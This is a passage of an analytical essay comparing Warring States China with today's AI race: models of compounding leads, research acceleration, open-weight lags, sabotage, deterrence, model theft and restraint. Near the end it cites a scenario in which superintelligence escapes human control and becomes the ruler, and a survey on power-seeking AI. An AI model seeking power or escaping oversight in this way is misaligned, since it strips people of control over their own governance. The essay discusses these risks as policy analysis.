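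That average combines two different periods. If China had one state from 1279 onwards, it must have had between two and three before then for the average to be 1.5. More than 80 percent of China's external conflicts were with nomads, and most of these came in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Wang suggests that a warmer climate had improved harvests, giving nomads more to plunder.

In 1069 the Song emperor Shenzong and his minister Wang Anshi responded to outside threats with reforms similar to Shang Yang's, including a national standing army and centralized finances. Qin had kept Shang Yang's reforms after both he and his patron died, but powerful Song officials fought the new programme and had it abolished in 1085, the year Shenzong died. In 1127 the Jurchen, a people from the northeast, drove the dynasty out of northern China.

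Yuhua Wang used tomb inscriptions to reconstruct the families of 137 leading politicians and find out why officials opposed reforms that might have saved the state. One leader of the reforms had relatives by blood and marriage all over the country, while one critic's relatives lived mostly in neighbouring provinces. Wang argues that an official whose family lived in one area could protect it more cheaply through a local kinship group than by paying taxes for a national army.

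Suppose, for example, that a family pays 10 a year to help defend one district through its kinship group, or 30 a year in taxes for an army that defends every district. An official whose relatives all live in one district saves 20 by opposing the tax. An official with relatives in five districts would pay 50 for local protection, so he saves 20 by supporting the tax and the stronger state it funds.

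On this account, local elites after 1127 kept the state just strong enough to function and relied on their own kinship groups for defence, justice and public works. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the Qing dynasty collected no more than 1 percent of the economy in taxes. Britain collected close to a fifth of its national income by the end of the wars against Napoleon. When British steamships attacked in the mid-nineteenth century, the Chinese army could barely defend itself.

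A peasant paying Qin's taxes might have envied one under the Qing, but low taxes left the Qing government with few reserves when it met a strong enemy. During the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64) it depended on local militias, and Wang thinks such local powers eventually overthrew the state.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the most important thing the Roman Empire did for Europe's later development was to disappear and never return. Rival states then had to compete for money, skilled people and new methods. A merchant or thinker whom one ruler drove out could go to another, and no court could stop the continent from exploring or trading. Scheidel believes that this competition eventually made modern economic growth possible.

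He also explains why no new empire replaced Rome. In western Europe, kings paid their warriors with land and let the Roman tax system decay, so none of them could raise enough to conquer the others. In northern China, conquerors from the steppe kept or revived the registration and taxation of farmers, and one of the states they founded became the base from which the Sui dynasty reunited the country in 589. This fits Hui's argument well, because each new conqueror in China could take over a working administration, while Charlemagne inherited little of one.

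Song China complicates both accounts. It had strong rivals on its borders, as Scheidel's theory requires, and it was one of the most inventive and commercial societies of its time, with paper money, widespread printing and gunpowder weapons. Yet this rivalry did not produce a government able to defend the north. Song officials knew how dangerous their enemies were, but enough of them preferred keeping their money to paying for defence.

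## Models of whether a lead in AI grows or erodes

Qin's lead grew through conquest, because each city it took helped pay for the next campaign and weakened a rival. A company that trains a better AI model takes nothing directly from its rivals, who can often work out how to do the same a few months later. For a lead in AI to grow as Qin's did, each gain would have to help produce the next. A better model might do this by speeding up AI research or by earning money to buy more computer chips.

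Such a process could end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it ever uses them that way. An actor that did could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton need not be a universal empire like Qin's, because other states could survive in it as long as they could not overrule that agency.

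### Growth that speeds up with size

If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1 and both grow at the same constant rate, the larger one stays twice the size of the smaller.

Now suppose that each economy's yearly growth rate is 0.1 times its size. The larger economy, at size 2, first grows at 20 percent a year and the smaller, at size 1, at 10 percent, and both speed up as they grow. An economy that starts at size *Y* reaches *Y*/(1 − 0.1*Yt*) after *t* years. After 4 years the larger has reached 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10, and the smaller 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6. At 5 years the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so the model must stop being realistic before then.

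In this example neither economy learns from the other. In a version with copying, the follower can make up part of the difference between the two growth rates, while the leader grows as before.

| Part of the difference the follower makes up | Follower's growth rate at the start | Follower's size at time 4 | Leader's size divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.67 | 6.0 |
| Half | 15% | 3.09 | 3.2 |
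| All | 20% | 5.00 | 2.0 |
| One and a half times | 25% | 6.91 | 1.4 |

A follower that makes up half the difference does much better than one that copies nothing, but it still falls further behind. To narrow the gap, it has to grow faster than the leader. Japan and China did this in the twentieth century by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

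Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that advanced AI could make real economies grow faster and faster. In his scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes over both mental and physical work. Today an economy can invest its output in machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could produce labour as well, so more output would bring more labour, which would raise output further. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

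He calculates how large a lead could become if one economy starts 50 percent larger than another and both follow the same path of accelerating growth. At 3 percent a year, the smaller economy needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size, and it stays 14 years behind as growth accelerates. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the larger economy is then 128 times the size of the smaller and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

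Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another and all had AGI, they would form a bloc three times as large and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1 percent to 8 percent, and a similar rise relative to other countries would take the United States to about 70 percent. This comparison is generous, because a small share is much easier to multiply than a large one.

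A group of allies could pass half of world output sooner. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent. Losing Australia alone, which produces 1.5 percent, would put the group below half. Unless AI first raised its members' combined share, the bloc would be as fragile as a *hezong* alliance that needed every member.

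No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML that an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to build. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this loss or withdraw from trade gradually, because an economy that doubled every year, or even every few weeks, would soon recover.

Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from the leader to others, more seriously. Rivals can take products apart, steal designs or train their own models on the leader's output. Sometimes an announcement is enough to help them. He writes that a performance graph published when OpenAI presented its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

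Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by putting their AI to work in, for example, German factories. The robots those factories built would then be in Germany, where others could study them and the government could tax their owners.

Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc could reach more than 99 percent of world output only if it started with more than half, was willing to accept lower output for a while, coordinated closely internally and made a determined effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the United States and its allies might do this to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending their existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

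The members of a winning bloc would have reason to fear a later split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop a faction from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, because governments can change their ideology. Zhao's rulers had similar reason to be cautious when they let Qin take half of Chu, because Qin later turned on them.

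Claiming resources in space is the closest equivalent to Qin's conquests. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have far more energy than any rival. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources in space. Even a proportional share could make a lead permanent. A country that produced 90 percent of world output because it had better technology would lose its lead once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up, unless it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources.

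Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but he does not rule it out. If a company owned $1 trillion of machinery that could reproduce itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He expected the first doublings to take about a year, so he thought the company would probably not outgrow the world. He later added that AI might be considerably more advanced when this growth began, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

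He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. He is least certain about how fast technology would spread after AGI. This matters because, in the table above, the same two economies can end up almost level or differ by a factor of six, depending on how much the follower copies.

### Sytsma's model of three gaps

Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models the same question mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). The title refers to a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter.

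The model has a leader and a follower, and its AI can fully replace human workers. Sytsma tracks three gaps between the two economies: the quality of their technology (*x*), how widely they use AI (*z*) and how much hardware they have to run it (*h*). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Once the leader's head start has faded, the gaps change as follows.

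| Gap | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Technology, *x* | *ax* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*) |
| Use of AI, *z* | *bz* + ρ*x* − τ × (any excess of *z* over *h*) |
| Hardware, *h* | *ch* + μ*y* |

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* measure how each gap affects its own growth. If *a* is negative, copying gradually closes the technology gap. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger.

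The other terms link the gaps to one another. The leader learns from using AI (β), and better AI gets more use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits AI use (τ). The income gap, *y*, equals *x* + *z* if hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly.

Under those conditions, the lead fades only if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than βρ. Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so *ab* is 0.04 and each gap would shrink by nearly a fifth a year on its own. Suppose also that the leader starts with twice the follower's income, and that technology and use each account for half of the logarithmic gap. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, and the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's falls to 1.3 after ten years and 1.1 after twenty. If copying is just as strong but β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the ratio grows to 6.6 after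 ten years and 168 after twenty.

A lead can also keep growing when hardware is scarce, if βμ is greater than *a*(*c* + μ). The leader then spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI, learns from using it and earns still more. This loop is the feedback in the model most like Qin's use of conquered land.

Sytsma had little data for choosing values. The range for *b*, −0.36 to −0.09, comes partly from how fast people adopted smartphones. β and ρ had no precedent, so they range from 0 to 1, and *a* ranges from −0.30 to 0.50. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from these ranges. Each gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and covered 20 years.

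In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In another 21 percent, the gap tended to close. The remaining 28 percent also met the mathematical test for a widening gap, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not change how often the gap closed.

These percentages depend heavily on the range for *a*. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the runs assumed that a technological lead reinforces itself. By Sytsma's count, a hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of these runs (roughly 78 percent) and in only 82 of the others (roughly 5 percent). If only a quarter of the runs had assumed a positive *a*, and these rates had stayed the same, a hundredfold gap would have appeared in about 24 percent of all runs instead of half.

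The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to justify. Sytsma derived it by assuming that automated research makes software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after others copy it. This gives a difference between two growth rates, which would add the same amount to the gap every year. But in the equations *a* multiplies the gap, so its effect grows with the gap.

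Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower acted once the leader had five times its income. Strong measures against the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs where *a* was negative, but only 12 percent of those where it was positive. Late resistance also achieved little for Qin's rivals, although they faced an army as well as a growing economy. Davidson sets military action aside, and Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and the non-economic side of the rivalry.

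### Faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI now speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

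*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

A lead in AI is more likely to compound if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, because progress can then keep accelerating. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

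But METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past. In Sytsma's model, *a* is positive only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's, and a rival with similar models may be getting much the same help. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may be pulling away from the others, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

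Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a small example of how a leader might try to block diffusion, which Davidson thinks it would need to do. So far this is one company's choice, whereas Davidson had in mind a government that could impose such secrecy on all AI companies.

### How far behind the followers are

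Open-weight models offer a way to measure diffusion, because anyone can download and run them. For each one, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

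Earlier open-weight models had similar delays. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. These few cases give no sign that the delay is growing, which favours models in which followers catch up. The delay varies by field, though. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks.

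Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company uses its best model for its own research before selling it, its real lead is longer than the lead measured from published dates. A leader that wanted to keep its advances from spreading would probably hold its models back for longer, so the true gap could grow while the measured gap stayed the same.

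The gap between a leader and a follower can grow even if the delay between them stays constant, as in Davidson's example of the two economies 14 years apart. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models learn to handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Since closed models have been doubling the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If progress became twice as fast and the delay stayed at 4.4 months, closed models would handle tasks about 3 times as long.

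Mozilla's figures also contain some evidence that open models are catching up. The length of the tasks they can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because a developer that relies on copying has less left to copy as it approaches the leader.

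Falling costs help followers too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country that waits three months pays roughly half as much for the same performance. The states that faced Qin, however, found reform harder the longer they waited. Cheaper AI also does less to close the gap at the frontier, because the leader can spend its savings on more AI research.

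## Whether rivals could check an AI leader

In *Welcome To The New Warring States*, Hui Huang, an independent scholar in Shanghai, compares AI rivalry to ancient China and calls AI the modern "iron". Huang imagines a leading power that rules without conquering anyone, because its AI runs so many of other countries' essential systems that they could not manage without it. Huang's early examples are LOGINK, a Chinese platform that collects data on ships and cargo, and the American company Palantir's contract for a data platform in England's health service. States would keep their flags and parliaments, but their independence might be only symbolic. This would be hegemony, not universal empire, and it could also be a singleton if no other state could overrule the leader.

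Iron is a poor explanation of Qin's victory, because Qin's rivals had iron too, and most of the weapons buried with the First Emperor's terracotta army are bronze. Huang's other explanation is better: Qin had consistent laws, standard administration and reliable rewards. If AI is like iron, all the major powers will have it, and the one that organizes itself best will gain most from it. Zhao and Chu fought Qin hard, and several of the conquered kingdoms rebelled within twelve years of unification. This counts against Huang's account of the logic of Qin's triumph, which is that once one system pulls decisively ahead, others may convert to it instead of resisting.

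The essay also compares Europe to the three successors of Jin, Japan to Qi, the Islamic world to Chu, and India, Canada and several others to Yan. It says the United States and China both behave like Qin. These comparisons are of little use for prediction. For example, Yan's most important act was to ruin Qi, but we can't infer from this how Canada will treat Japan.

The idea of rule through embedded systems is more useful. Dependence on these systems would grow one contract at a time, much as Qin took a few cities at a time, so there might never be an obvious moment to resist. But a government can replace a foreign port system if somebody else sells a good one. Huang's scenario therefore works only if the leader's rivals have already fallen behind, and they have several ways to avoid falling behind.

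### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate them through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every power knows this, none should try to dominate the others. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like it may be the default, and describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

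Sabotage, unlike a *hezong* alliance, needs only one capable state, so states would not have to agree on who should command. If several states were capable, however, each would still prefer that another risk retaliation.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual sabotage lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to them and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

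| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack | Fully automated AI research would justify one, and vague threats can also deter |
| Automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks | Most projections say months or years |
| Rivals may misjudge how advanced a project is | Spies already watch AI projects, and agreed inspections could help |
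| The victim can rebuild or move its data centres | Powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years |
| A state that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged | Protecting a project is expensive and slows it down |
| An attack could start a nuclear war | The race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without the scheme |

The last reply is true but does not make the threat more believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

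A rough calculation shows why the threat of an attack becomes more believable as the leader approaches success. Suppose a government thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination by its rival, and that an attack would halve the chance of domination. If that chance is 10 percent, the attack lowers it by 5 points and is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below 2.5 percent. If the chance is 80 percent, the attack lowers it by 40 points and is worthwhile if the risk is below 20 percent. However, an attack launched later has less time to work.

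The kinds of attack that remain possible also matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects this heavily. But leaving a company open to Chinese sabotage also exposes it to Chinese theft and to criminals.

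Sabotage could probably delay an AI leader, and the prospect of it might make governments more careful. But sabotage is a weak basis for a lasting balance, because a government would have to attack a nuclear power over something it cannot see clearly.

### Nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AI will let anyone conquer a nuclear power. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, a state like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. With nuclear weapons, North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and an attacker's larger economy or army makes little difference.

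Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for example, presumably wants to keep power more than any American president wants to remove him.

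To end this protection, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 200 only 13 percent of the time. Even if the chance rises to 99.9 percent, at least one weapon survives 18 percent of the time. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the defender can add decoys, hide submarines or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

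The chances might not be independent, though, because a cyberattack that disabled the command system could stop every weapon at once. Fearon proposes isolating these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and he thinks damage to them would probably be temporary anyway. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge, but he considers this fanciful.

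Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think any particular defence will fail, and Fearon at least identifies what an attacker would have to overcome.

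False beliefs could be dangerous too, since a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might fire first in a crisis. LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence matters more than the AI race, because the winner will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and everyone is in danger if AI threatens it, no matter who wins.

Nuclear weapons do much less to prevent the kind of dominance Huang describes. No government would threaten nuclear war because a foreign company runs its ports, or because its own AI companies are losing customers. An AI leader could still gain control bit by bit if it never made a single demand serious enough to provoke such a threat. And most countries have no nuclear weapons.

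### Stealing models

A trained AI model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them gets the result of years of research. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, cites RAND experts' finding that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

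A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it, so theft closes what Sytsma calls the technology gap but not the hardware gap. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. If each country used all its clusters to run the same model, the United States could run five times as many copies.

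A stolen model also goes out of date. If the leader uses AI to improve its models every few weeks, a rival has to keep stealing new ones, and the leader can use the same AI to find and remove spies. Theft therefore works best when progress is fairly slow, but rivals also need it least then.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Segal describes AI power as bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to become strong in at least one area, such as chips, energy or data centres. He doubts they can realistically become independent in AI if models keep needing enormous amounts of money and computing power. If AI also starts to improve itself quickly, he thinks they may never catch up.

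By Segal's figures, all the countries other than the United States and China together had about 10 percent of computing performance. Even with China, they would have had only a third as much as the United States. By the earlier coalition arithmetic, a leader with more than half of the total is too strong for all the others combined.

But a coalition could check the leader without matching its computing power if it controlled something the leader cannot do without. Making the most advanced chips requires ASML's machines, and factories in Taiwan make a large share of those chips. None of the six states that faced Qin had comparable leverage. A joint embargo would hurt a leader quickly, although it would also hurt the countries that imposed it and encourage the leader to build replacements.

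The leader could offer each member a separate deal, much as Qin did. A country that kept its factories open might get the best models months before its neighbours. Japan, South Korea and several European countries depend on the United States for their defence, which would give each another good reason to accept. Fear of China would also make it harder for them to side with China against the United States, just as Yan could not easily treat distant Qin as a greater danger than Qi.

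### Promises of restraint

A leader could also try to make others less afraid of it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would benefit too, because a frightened rival might start a war to stop it from gaining that advantage.

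A promise of restraint by the United States could fail for two main reasons. The power it might gain could be so large that any penalty for breaking the promise would seem trivial. Its intentions could also change, either because new people took office or because the same people behaved differently once they could dominate others. Qin illustrates both. Its king asked Zhao for peace in 279 BCE, took half of Chu, and then attacked Zhao in 262.

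Most ordinary ways of making a promise believable do not work well here. Spending money to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would gain even more from avoiding a war and would willingly spend the same amount. A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but a state that dominated the world might not care about it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about escrow, in which the United States would lose valuable assets if it broke its word, but those assets would have to be worth more than world domination.

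A stronger guarantee would make the harmful action impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help attack other countries' sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Other governments would also need to know that the United States had no secret models without this restriction, and that its approved models would not design an unrestricted successor.

Weaker assurances may still be useful, because rivals are uncertain. Suppose China's leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their government. The overall risk is 10 percent. If better assurances reduce the 40 percent to 20 percent, the risk falls to 5 percent, which might be low enough to prevent a war. The same assurances would achieve little if China's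 leaders were sure that the advantage was real and about to arrive.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, treats such agreements as early steps towards keeping the use of force subject to human judgment.

The two presidents' agreement does not stop either country from using a lead in AI against the other. Patell and Guest warn that private diplomatic assurances are "cheap talk", because a government loses nothing by making them. But they argue that regular talks let governments negotiate stronger commitments and find out whether the other side believes them. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet seem to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public. If they are right, both governments still have time to make commitments that each can check.

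### Continuing rivalry, a singleton or rule by AI

If these checks work, several powers will go on using AI to compete with each other, which would be the selection equilibrium that Waltz's theory predicts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why this could end badly even if no AI ever rebels. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human workers, soldiers and officials, that need disappears. A state that waits for humans to make decisions may fall behind one that lets AI make them faster, so each state is under pressure to hand over a little more control.

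Suppose half of the world economy runs entirely on AI and grows by 20 percent a year. The other half grows by 15 percent because people still check the important decisions. After a century the first half is about 70 times larger than the second. The people in the slower half may be rich by our standards, but they would find it hard to defend themselves or to influence anything outside their borders.

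This argument closely fits Hui's account of the bargain between rulers and peasants, which weakened in China when the wars ended. AI could weaken such a bargain while rivalry continued, because a ruler with automated armies and factories would need few people even in wartime.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could stop such a process. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argues that unrestrained competition might eventually favour beings that work and multiply efficiently but enjoy nothing, and that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. It could, for example, ban removing humans from government to gain an advantage, and nobody outside its control could break the ban. His fuller definition, quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues' *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), adds that the agency at the top must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy. A singleton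 could be a democratic world government created by treaty, so it need not begin with one country's victory.

But a singleton that can stop harmful competition can also stop harmless competition, and its subjects would have no rival state to flee to. Even if it ruled badly, it might last much longer than the Qin dynasty, because AI guards and officials would not revolt as Qin's conscripts did.

Both outcomes assume that people decide what AI does, at least to begin with. Rendall and colleagues describe a third, in which superintelligence escapes human control and becomes the ruler. A race makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever takes the most risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

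The closest Chinese parallel to this outcome is Jin, whose dukes lost their state to the noble families they had rewarded with land. A government that relied on AI to beat its rivals could make the same mistake, and its rivals could not prevent that mistake by forming a better alliance.

### Comparing an AI leader with Qin

**Number of rivals.** Seven large states competed in Warring States China, while only two countries now lead in AI. Having only two prevents some of the buck-passing that helped Qin, since China cannot expect another country to stop the United States. But the United States has only one serious rival to overcome and already has most of the computing power, whereas Qin held about half of the Warring States' territory only after a century of reform. Overall, the smaller number of rivals makes dominance more likely than it was then.

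Nuclear weapons make a universal empire much less likely today than it was in Warring States China, unless AI can disarm every nuclear state at about the same time. When Qin conquered Han in 230 BCE, Han had no way to destroy Qin's capital, but any nuclear power facing conquest today could threaten the attacker's cities. Nuclear weapons make hegemony only a little less likely, because a leader can gain a great deal of influence without invading anyone.

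**Absorption of defeated states.** Qin's victories gave it land, taxes and soldiers for the next war. A company that wins customers from a rival gets their money and can hire the rival's researchers, but it does not get the rival's laboratories or chips. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. Qin similarly attracted Shang Yang from the east. Because a company gains less from beating a rival than Qin did, dominance is less likely, unless AI research compounds by itself. If an AI leader did take over other countries, AI could make them cheaper to govern than Qin's conquests were.

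**Visibility of the threat.** Qin seemed weak for decades, and its rivals had more obvious enemies. Governments today are discussing the danger of AI dominance before anyone has achieved it, which should make dominance less likely. But they know much less about the models that companies keep private than about those they release. A king could count the cities he had lost, but AI capabilities are hard to count or measure, as Rendall and colleagues note. If an AI leader could gain in months the dominance that took Qin a century, an early general warning might not help, and the leader would be harder to stop than Qin was.

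**Ease of imitation.** By Hui's dates, Qin needed 68 years to catch up with Qi. In December 2026, the best open-weight AI model was about three months behind the leading model. A rival can also download or steal a model, whereas nobody could govern another country with a copy of Qin's household registers. This is a strong reason to think dominance is less likely than it was in Warring States China. The reason would be weaker if leaders stopped releasing their best models, or if a lag of a few months came to mean a very large difference in ability.

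Qin raised its armies from its own population, whereas an American AI leader needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. The leader is therefore more like Napoleon, whose allies could desert him. This dependence makes dominance less likely, at least until the leader can produce the machines and chips itself.

The American government also depends on private companies at home. Segal reports that the government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk while still using its model in military operations. European kings had similar trouble with the contractors who supplied their armies. China's government controls its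 technology companies more firmly, and in this respect looks more like Qin.
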